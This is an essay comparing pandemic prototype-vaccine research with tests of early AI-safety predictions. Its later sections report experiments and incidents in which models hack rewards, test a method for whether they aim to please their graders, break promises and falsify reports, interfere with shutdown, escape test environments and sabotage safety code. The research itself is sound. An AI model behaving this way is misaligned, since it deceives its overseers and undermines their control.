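| 11 January | 1 | The spike design is ready |
| 15 January | 5 | Production for human trials has begun |
| 16 March | 66 | The first volunteer receives a dose |
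| 27 July | 199 | The final trial begins |
| 18 December | 343 | American regulators authorise the vaccine |

The final trial enrolled 30,420 people, half of whom received a placebo. COVID-19 made 185 people ill in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 94.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 89.3 to 96.8).

### What else the vaccine needed

Designing the vaccine took one of the 343 days, and testing and manufacturing took most of the rest. The American government committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna's vaccine and ordered 100 million doses before anyone knew whether it worked. NIH ran the final trial through a network it had assembled largely from existing groups for testing HIV drugs and vaccines, so the long search for an HIV vaccine helped produce one for COVID-19. The failure to contain the pandemic also helped, because the trial would have taken longer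 if fewer people had been catching the disease.

Other vaccines give some idea of how much the prolines mattered. *Proscan* reports that most approved COVID-19 vaccines use them, including Pfizer and BioNTech's, which Britain authorised on 2 December 2020. The Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, which Britain authorised four weeks later, uses an unaltered spike. Its efficacy in early trials was about 70 per cent, against 95 per cent for Pfizer's, but the two vaccines differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the prolines. An mRNA vaccine from the German company CureVac used the prolines but had an efficacy of only 48 per cent in its 2021 trial, perhaps because of its dose, its chemistry or the new variants then circulating.

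So the two-proline change was neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful vaccine, and without it the first one might have arrived only weeks later. But the earlier research produced more than this change, so it may have saved more than weeks. Oxford's scientists had already tried their carrier, a harmless chimpanzee virus, in a MERS vaccine, and nearly every developer knew from SARS and MERS that the spike was the right target. Nobody knows how long it would have taken to learn all this during the pandemic.

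The scientists were also lucky that the virus was a coronavirus. Before 2020, much medical concern was about bird flu, and NIH and Moderna had been planning to rehearse a rapid response with Nipah virus, which belongs to another family. *Viral Prototypes for Pandemic Preparedness* (2023) acknowledges that the success rested on decades of coronavirus research and that scientists are less prepared for other families. NIH's workshop summary, *Scientists Discuss Prototype Pathogens for Pandemic Preparedness* (2023), covers ten families with high pandemic potential. Many viruses in these families have no vaccine or treatment even in advanced development.

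MERS still had no approved human vaccine in late 2024, according to *Newcastle Disease Virus Displaying an Ectodomain of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus*. The disease infects few people, so a vaccine would be hard to test and even harder to sell. In 2019, anyone judging MERS research by whether it had produced a MERS vaccine would have called it a failure.

### Why the findings transferred

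The new coronavirus's spike shares about three quarters of its amino acids with the SARS spike and fewer than half with the MERS spike. But all three fold in much the same way, including at the link where the prolines are added. By 2020 researchers had already used this change to stabilise the spikes of MERS, SARS and HKU1, a virus that causes colds, so they were applying a tested method to a related virus. They could also check the result quickly, and in February 2020 they published an image showing the new spike, with the prolines, in the intended shape.

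The stand-in was useful because researchers could measure the structure it shared with the new virus. Before the new virus's genome was published, they could test the design on several known relatives, and afterwards they could find the matching positions in the new virus. Nobody can yet compare present and future AI systems in this way.

Even a well-understood structure supports only some conclusions. *Proscan* notes that scientists have also used a proline to stabilise the outer protein of HIV, but this has not been enough to produce a vaccine. No one could have worked out from the MERS spike how easily the new coronavirus would spread, or that its variants would escape much of the protection against infection within two years.

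### Disease X and the 100-day target

WHO added Disease X, a placeholder for an unknown pathogen, to its priority list in 2018. Corbett and colleagues call COVID-19 the "Pathogen X event" that people had long predicted. But SARS and MERS were on the list under their own names, so funders already had a reason to pay for coronavirus research. A better test of preparing for unknown diseases would be a pandemic from a pathogen family that had previously caused little disease.

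*Public health round-up* reports that in July 2024 WHO and the vaccine coalition CEPI asked researchers to study whole families of pathogens that can infect people, regardless of their perceived risk. Adalja and Inglesby (2025), in *Viral Families With Pandemic Potential*, prefer a shorter list, limited to families that can spread widely through the air and lack vaccines or drugs. They leave out the smallpox family because countries already stockpile vaccines that protect against several of its members. A shorter list would save money, but the airborne criterion would have excluded HIV. That is consistent with their aim, since they are concerned with fast pandemics and HIV spread slowly, but it may be a reason for others to study the remaining families.

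CEPI aims to have a safe, effective and accessible vaccine within as little as 100 days of identifying a new threat. allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future* reproduces the coalition's statement that this could have saved more than 8 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic. The estimate comes from an organisation raising money to pursue the target, and it describes the benefit of meeting the target without showing that this is possible.

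The 2020 timetable shows how difficult it would be. The first volunteer received a dose on day 66, and the second dose came 28 days later. The final trial only counted illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose. Even if all 30,420 participants had received their first dose on day 66, the count could not have started until day 108.

Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute until 2022, called the target "wishful thinking in some respects" in the interview *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*. He thought researchers could save time by running the first safety trial on a prototype beforehand, then taking the adapted vaccine straight to an efficacy trial. With enough cases, they might have evidence within 100 days that the vaccine worked. He was more doubtful about making enough doses for everyone, which took 300 days in 2020 despite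 the American government's huge programme.

### Ebola in 2025 and 2026

Several viruses cause Ebola. Ervebo, a licensed vaccine, protects against the most common one, Zaire virus, but Marzi and Feldmann (2024) warned in *Filovirus vaccines as a response paradigm for emerging infectious diseases* that this progress had not extended to the other viruses. In May 2026, health officials declared an outbreak of one of them, Bundibugyo virus, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Scientists had known about the virus since 2007, but there was no approved vaccine for it.

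Oxford scientists adapted the carrier from their COVID-19 vaccine for a Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine and went from concept to a first human trial in eight weeks, according to The Nation Thailand's *Oxford vaccinates first volunteer in Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine trial* (2026). An Indian manufacturer made about 620,000 doses in two weeks. But the first participant in an efficacy trial received the vaccine on 30 November, at least six months after officials declared the outbreak. By then, confirmed cases had risen from 2,905 in late July to over 12,100, and nearly 6,000 people had died, according to allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026).

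Uganda had been much better prepared for Sudan virus, another relative. IAVI (2025), a non-profit vaccine developer, had started a safety trial of its candidate in 2023 and already had doses in the country. Officials confirmed an outbreak on 30 January 2025, and the first participants in a trial had received the vaccine by 3 February. The outbreak ended after 14 cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked.

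Having a vaccine already in storage evidently saves months, even when a new one can be designed quickly. Graham and Corbett's plan would test vaccines in humans only for the representative viruses and would stop at animal tests for other known threats. That may be too little for a virus that has already killed people, as Bundibugyo had.

It is also unclear how much a vaccine for one virus protects against a related one. IAVI says Zaire vaccines do not protect against Sudan virus. Laboratory and animal tests suggest that Ervebo, a Zaire vaccine, may give some protection against Bundibugyo, according to WFTV's *A new vaccine being tested in Congo aims to halt the spread* (2026). A trial in people began in October, and a WHO official quoted in Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* expected results to take several months. Oxford's candidate does not depend on cross-protection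 between viruses, because it carries a protein from Bundibugyo.

### Cuts to American funding

The American government, which paid for much of the coronavirus research, has since cut its support for similar work. In May 2025 it cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other diseases. In August it ended 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, as Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026) reports. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to safer, broader vaccines. Protection against infection does fade, and new variants escape it, but protection against severe illness has lasted better.

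Marty Makary, the head of the US drug regulator, gave a different reason. In BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026), he said he believed in the technology but that companies had made over $50 billion from it and could pay for their own research. This argument is reasonable for seasonal flu vaccines, which companies can sell every year, but much weaker for a disease that may never arrive. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* makes a similar point about Nipah virus. Work on it could help against a group of viruses, but a company deciding whether to invest would count only the sales of one vaccine.

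Other funders have replaced a small part of the money. Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026) reports that CEPI gave $54.3 million to Moderna's bird flu vaccine, about 7 per cent of the cancelled contract. CEPI has also committed up to $58.5 million to an mRNA vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, which entered its first trial in August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* (2026). CEPI wants $2.5 billion for its work from 2027 to 2031, on top of the $1.1 billion it already has. In September, CEPI (2026) announced that Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom had pledged $240 million.

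NIH's infectious disease institute, where Graham and Corbett did their work, is changing its priorities too. HealthDay's *NIH Institute Told To Drop ‘Biodefense’ and 'Pandemic Preparedness' Language From Website* (2026) reports that the institute's leaders want to concentrate on diseases that Americans currently face. This applies the opportunity cost argument for present harms to about a third of a $6.6 billion budget. But the same argument would have counted against coronavirus research in 2017, when hardly any Americans had caught SARS or MERS.

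### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Laboratories found he had caught a swine virus whose surface proteins resembled those of the virus blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. The swine virus had infected up to 230 soldiers at the base. In March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine between October and December.

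The pandemic never came. Officials stopped the campaign because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis from which most patients recover. The vaccine probably caused about one case for every 100,000 people who received it, or at least 400 in total.

Scientists could work out what to put in a vaccine from the new virus's resemblance to the 1918 virus, but not how well it would spread. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to everyone. Officials could have stored the doses and waited for a second outbreak. Waiting was also risky, because flu can spread faster than clinics can vaccinate people, but by October eight months had passed without anyone finding the virus spreading outside Fort Dix.

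The campaign is therefore a weak objection to research on prototype viruses, which exposes only trial volunteers to a vaccine until there is an outbreak. It is a stronger objection to programmes that commit people to acting on a forecast without requiring them to check later whether it still looks right.

### Prediction or surveillance?

In 2018 the biologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen argued in *Nature* that governments should spend money on surveillance rather than on predicting pandemics. They were responding to a proposal to spend more than a billion dollars cataloguing most of the unknown viruses in mammals and birds. They agreed that such a survey would teach biologists a lot about how viruses evolve. But very few viruses have caused a pandemic, so researchers have little data for predicting which of hundreds of thousands of candidates will cause the next one.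 Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen recommended monitoring people who live and work close to animals, and sequencing new infections quickly.

Experience supports their doubts. In 2009 many specialists were watching bird flu in Asia when a swine flu pandemic emerged in North America. *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure* compares the priority lists of four major institutions, including WHO and CEPI. Systematic searches for animal viruses in this century had not given any of the lists a new virus that can jump to humans. Scientists first isolated most of the listed viruses well before 2000, during each virus's first recorded outbreak in people.

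That test is somewhat unfair because the lists mostly name viruses that have already made people ill. A virus found in a bat can be useful without being on them. The patent on the two-proline design covers WIV1, a relative of SARS that researchers reported finding in Chinese bats in 2013. Graham and Corbett, who want more searching for viruses, also argue that the sequencing laboratories would help doctors diagnose patients and track outbreaks, and so could pay for themselves.

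The vaccine researchers only had to predict that some coronavirus would cause trouble, not which one, and that was a fair guess after two outbreaks in about ten years. They also relied on surveillance, because they could not place the prolines until they had the new virus's genome. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had sequenced it from a patient in Wuhan, and Holmes posted it for him on a website that Rambaut runs.

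## AI failures predicted in advance and tested on later systems

Vaccine researchers could test their designs on known coronaviruses years before the COVID-19 pandemic. The first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI had no comparable systems to test their claims on, so for a long time they could only argue for them. Today's AI models are capable enough for researchers to test some of those claims.

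### Predictions from 2008 to 2019

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless people explicitly counteracted them. His example was a chess-playing robot. As he later summarized the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), a robot that is switched off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said the robot would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

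In the talk, the robot could cheat if its goal was to make the number in its win counter as large as possible, because it could raise the number without playing. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as what they wanted to happen in the world. That is difficult for developers who train models with rewards, because they have to base the reward on something they can measure.

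Nick Bostrom developed the argument in a 2012 paper and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He held that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence.

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with systems much closer to those of the time. One of its five problems was reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. Programs had already been finding loopholes in their scoring rules for years, and *Concrete Problems* predicted that there would be more loopholes as agents and their surroundings became more complicated.

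In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four colleagues warned that a system might learn a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its developers intended, like the agent that went to the coin's usual spot after researchers had moved the coin. This can happen because developers reward behaviour during training, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. Hubinger's group also warned that a system that understood its situation might behave well only while training could still change it.

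### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Critics said Omohundro and Bostrom were attributing human instincts to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) responded with a mathematical argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent's surroundings as a finite set of states, and the agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

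They define the power an agent has in state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent receives whatever it does next. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average covers many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front converts a total into an amount per step.

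Power here means having options, which raise the reward an agent can expect. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck for ever in one state, such as being switched off, can expect ½ per step. If it can choose which of two states to stay in, it gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages ⅔. With three states to choose from, the average is ¾.

The main theorem is about agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run. Suppose a machine can either accept permanent shutdown or keep running and settle in any one of 99 other states. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other states makes it best to keep running. Every reward function that favours shutdown has counterparts like this, so shutdown can never be best under a majority of reward functions. If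 all 100 rewards are different, shutdown is best in only one of every hundred ways of assigning them to the states.

Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. For most reward functions, avoiding the ghosts is best, even when the rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score, because a dead player can reach only one final screen. The proof does not assume human-like instincts, so the critics' objection on that point does not apply to it.

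In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", "most reward functions" means most of the possible ways to assign rewards, but developers do not pick one at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think it may be hard to specify a reward that creates no bad incentives. They also point out that real systems rarely follow optimal policies or observe everything around them, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They had not worked out when an agent that gains options takes them away from anyone else.

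Even in the model, seeking power is not always the best way to reach a goal. In one example, an agent chooses between a road that leads to all three possible destinations and a road that leads more directly to two of them. The first road gives the agent more power, but it is the best choice for only a third of goals.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It covers a range of decision-making methods, including some that involve learning. This brings the mathematics closer to real systems, but the sequel still does not weight goals by how likely developers are to instil them.

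In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) separates three claims that people tend to conflate: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. The argument that AI threatens human extinction or permanent loss of control needs the third claim. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He grants that the theorem supports a version of the second claim for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but he is right that this is far from establishing the third.

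Alexander Turner, who led the work on the theorem, came to doubt its relevance. In the 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into power-seeking theorems. He attributed this to having accepted the common idea that reinforcement learning (training a system with rewards) produces systems that try to maximise reward. He had lost confidence that the theorems described the systems people were building, though he had found no mistake in the proofs. Any theory about a technology that does not exist yet carries this risk.

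### Bad behaviour that spread

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a failure that none of the early papers had described. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means that they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and did not mention the flaw. The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers.

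Two comparisons helped identify the cause. The change did not appear in a model fine-tuned on secure code, or in one fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change, and the apparent bad intention behind it seems to have mattered.

The effect is also inconsistent. It was strongest in GPT-4o and one openly available model, and even those often answered normally. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict a fine-tuned model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning, which suggests that the misbehaviour depends on what the model had already learned.

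In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking could spread in a similar way. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used rewards to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat made the test program stop early and report success. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in tests it had never trained on. When working on code for AI safety research, for instance, it tried to undermine the work 12 per cent of the time.

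Ordinary safety training fixed the model's behaviour in conversations but not in some longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A plausible explanation is that the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being the kind of system that breaks rules. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, caution that this remedy is only partial and can still have undesirable effects.

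The Anthropic team had taught the model about the cheats and chosen tasks where they would work. The experiment therefore shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat in realistic training, but not how often this happens in models that companies release.

### Pleasing the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI asked whether training with rewards teaches a model to aim for high marks from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Researchers can't tell just by watching the model, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for high marks behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developers want.

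To separate the grader's influence from the users', the researchers changed what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader preferred one trivial code style, such as single quotation marks, while users preferred the opposite, such as double quotation marks. The other copy read the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the grader evidently had more influence than the users. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The team also avoided putting the preferences in the instructions, because models sometimes recognised such instructions as a test.

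To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The team had reasons to think this model's training had worked poorly, but the result still casts doubt on the method's precision.

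They then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from one training run, before any safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each snapshot, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the others grew as training went on. The gaps between the other three changed much less.

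Quotation marks are harmless, so the team repeated the experiment to test honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its programming task only by using that tool.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
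| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them nearly seventyfold in the late one. The late snapshot was already breaking the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it less honest. It became much more honest once it believed that the grader wanted honesty. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

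The team also tested two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one coding style, the grader's average advantage was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the advantage was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and two of the four main sets of coding tasks gave mixed results. They also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably. This matters most for a negative result, which could mean either that the model was indifferent to its grader or that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. It matters less for the trend across snapshots, because the team used the same method on each one.

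### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that some of this field is repeating the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach language to apes. They focus on research into "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. All of them worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and wrote that they wanted better evidence because they took the risks seriously.

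In the late 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who raised a chimpanzee called Nim, also had high hopes until he recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been giving Nim cues without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funding for the field collapsed.

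Summerfield and colleagues think that AI researchers likewise rely too much on anecdotes. In one story from 2023, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People often repeat this story without mentioning that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

They also complain that many studies lack a proper comparison. In one, models played chess against a much stronger program while researchers looked for cheating. The evidence that o3 cheated was convincing, since it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of games. But the researchers' definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad moves.

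Another complaint is that a frightening story can make ordinary behaviour look sinister. Nobody would worry about a model that wavered between two desserts because it was told to recommend one but learned that the other was better. When the conflicting instructions are to finish a task and to shut down, the same wavering is taken as evidence that AI resists human control. Summerfield and colleagues also object to saying that a model "pretends" or is "willing" to do harm when the experiment cannot establish that state of mind. They compare models to actors, who can play a gangster convincingly without being violent themselves.

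They answer several objections they expected from other researchers, including that anecdotes are good enough when the worst case is a catastrophe. They reply that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and you need repeated observations to tell which. They are right about tendencies, but a single reproducible failure refutes a claim that a safeguard always works.

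They make a large concession in accepting that chimpanzees stayed the same while AI models keep improving. Nim would never have learned grammar however long Terrace waited, but a claim that is false of one AI model may be true of its successor a year later. This makes careful measurement more valuable, because people can see a change only if they know how earlier models behaved.

Another objection is that a model able to scheme is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues think this is a lesser danger because people can tell an obedient model what to do, but that is reassuring only if those people mean well.

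### Did the experimenters put the result in?

The experiments by Betley, MacDiarmid and Højmark avoid several of these faults because they compare otherwise similar models and count how often each behaviour occurs. Summerfield and colleagues single out Betley's experiments for their careful tests of when the effect appears. But all three teams created the conditions they studied, so it is fair to ask whether they simply found what they had put in.

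Betley's team trained language models on insecure code, and the models then made statements hostile to humans. The team came across this by accident while working on a different question. Before publishing, they had other researchers rate a list of possible results that included the real ones, and the researchers found the real ones very surprising. If the experiment had been designed to produce a dramatic result, these researchers would hardly have been surprised, since they were the people most inclined to expect it.

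MacDiarmid's team expected that cheating might spread, and they trained the model to cheat. Their experiment is like infecting laboratory animals to see what a virus does. It can show that one thing causes another, but not how common either is outside the laboratory.

The trend in o3 is better evidence on that point, because it comes from OpenAI's own training run. Højmark and colleagues said in advance that training with rewards should make a model more sensitive to its grader. A flat trend would have counted against that prediction.

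In some laboratory tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, as Omohundro expected. But language models learn from human writing, which includes stories about machines that resist being shut down and probably Omohundro's own papers. A model may be imitating what it was trained on, or it may be resisting shutdown as a means to an end, as his chess robot would. The behaviour could be dangerous in either case, but only the second explanation would support Omohundro's reasoning, and the tests so far do not clearly separate the two.

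### Behaviour outside designed tests

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other computer systems. Nobody had arranged these incidents as demonstrations, so the complaint about contrived stories does not apply to them. They show that containment can fail in practice, which people had previously discussed mostly as a possibility.

The disclosed incidents are weaker evidence of why agents behave this way. An agent may leave its environment because that is the quickest way to complete its task, without any general tendency to protect itself or gain power. The disclosures also came from the companies responsible, and nobody can calculate a rate from a few incidents without knowing how many similar agents stayed in their environments.

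Routine checks have also found models paying attention to their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning in these episodes had mentioned grading. They also cite METR, which evaluates AI models and in June 2026 detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

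### Which predictions could have failed

A prediction deserves credit only if events could have proved it wrong. The table gives a test for four of the early claims.

| Claim | What would have counted against it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost any advanced AI will try to stay switched on (Omohundro, 2008) | Nothing definite, because he gave no date and exempted systems whose designers had counteracted the tendency | Some models interfere with shutdown in some laboratory tests |
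| Training with rewards is a poor way to give AI human values (Bostrom, 2014) | Useful, mostly well-behaved systems trained in this way | Such systems are in wide use |
| Agents will find more ways to cheat as they become more complex (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) | Cheating that faded once models understood what people wanted | Cheating persists in the most capable models |
| A system can learn a goal other than the intended one (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) | Repeated failure to produce an example | Clear examples in simple game-playing agents, and indirect evidence in language models |

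Chess programs have played far better than any human for years, and none of them resists being switched off. This does not refute Omohundro's claim, because he was describing machines that could understand what a switch does. But his claim ruled out little, since supporters can explain any well-behaved system by saying that it is not advanced enough yet or that its designers took precautions.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) predicted that AI systems would keep exploiting loopholes in their tasks as they became more capable. This could have proved wrong, since it was reasonable at the time to hope that a more intelligent system would grasp the point of a task and stop. Models now understand their tasks very well, but they still cheat. This is probably the clearest success among the early predictions, though also the most modest, since it extended a pattern people had already seen.

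One example was enough to prove Hubinger's claim that a system *can* learn the wrong goal, and researchers provided several in 2022, including an agent that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that these systems were very simple and that broader training leaves less room for such mistakes. The o3 results partly address his objection, because o3 was a large, broadly trained model. They show only that its beliefs about the grader increasingly affected what it did, not that it had a fixed goal of its own.

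Bostrom's prediction that a capable system would pursue the reward itself instead of the values behind it has held up worst. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner calls this a deep confusion and says it led Bostrom to dismiss what became the best available tools for alignment. Bostrom was writing about systems far more capable than today's, so current products can't show whether he was right. Turner's own view, that training with rewards does not by itself make a system care about reward, also looks less secure now, because the late snapshots of o3 acted increasingly as if they cared about it.

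### Which early work people used

In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system when nobody can write down exactly what they want. People watch two short clips of its behaviour and choose the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and its predictions are used to reward the system. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

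Researchers tested training with human preferences on video games and simulated robots, much as vaccine researchers work on a prototype virus. The method transferred well to language models. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach.

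The early experiments also revealed a weakness that remains. People judged clips of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and they rewarded what looked right. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Christiano and colleagues could observe this because they had a working system, whereas Omohundro could only describe his robot and its win counter.

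MIRI's mathematical programme has had much less practical effect. In the 2010s its researchers studied how an idealised agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, how it could trust a more intelligent successor, and how to make it accept correction. AI companies do not use the resulting theorems to train their models, and in 2024 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication.

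Judging MIRI's work by its use in products is harsh, because the work was meant to clarify a problem, and some of its ideas spread. Its researchers popularised the term "corrigibility" for an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, and AI companies now use the word. Scott Garrabrant, one of Hubinger's co-authors in 2019, worked at MIRI. But the institute had hoped for a theory to guide the design of safe systems, and so far it has not produced one that developers can use.

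Early writers on AI safety mostly failed to foresee language models. They tended to imagine a machine with an explicit goal, such as winning at chess, and worried that it would take instructions too literally. In 2019, Stuart Russell gave the example of a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it and explained why it would be wrong. Models that learn from human writing turned out to understand human values much better than the early writers had expected.

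But asking a model for its opinion tests only whether it understands what people want, and Bostrom's worry was about whether it would care. In one of the promise experiments, the late o3 snapshot recalled that OpenAI's leaders treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would want the task finished, and broke the promise.

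## What AI researchers say about working on future risks

The people who test AI models for deception and cheating are a small part of the field. Katja Grace, who wrote the studies of Szilárd and Asilomar, also leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which covers a much larger group. Her research project, AI Impacts, sends it to people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. The survey includes an unusually direct question about whether a problem with future AI systems is worth working on now.

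*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers, about 15 per cent of those contacted, carried out in autumn 2023. One set of questions began by summarising Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who answered, 41 per cent called this a very important problem, and another 13 per cent placed it among the most important in the field. Most also thought it harder (36 per cent) or much harder (21 per cent) than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. On a separate question, 70 per cent said that society should give AI safety research more priority than it does.

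### How the answers fit together

An important problem may not be the best use of a researcher's next hour, because progress on it may be slow. If one problem is three times as important as another but an hour's work on it produces a third as much progress, an hour on either is worth the same. Most respondents thought Russell's problem unusually hard, so they may have reasoned this way. Others may have agreed with Hanson that such work should wait.

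The questions also called for different comparisons, one between Russell's problem and other problems in AI, and the other between the priority safety research should have and the priority society already gives it. A respondent could therefore consider work on Russell's problem only as valuable as work on other AI problems and still want society to prioritize safety research more.

"AI safety research" covered far more than Russell's problem. Grace and her team defined it as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, not at making AI more capable. Their examples included long-term existential risks, policy research and work on making models easier to interpret. Half of the respondents also saw an example about reducing bias in models, which made no significant difference to their answers. The 70 per cent therefore probably includes people who mainly want work on present harms, and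 it does not measure support for research on hypothetical technology. The answer was also easy to give because respondents did not have to say what should get less priority.

### Changes since 2016

The share of surveyed AI researchers who wanted more priority for AI safety research rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023, according to the journal version of the study (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Respondents in the later surveys also rated Russell's problem as more important, more urgent and harder than the 2016 respondents did.

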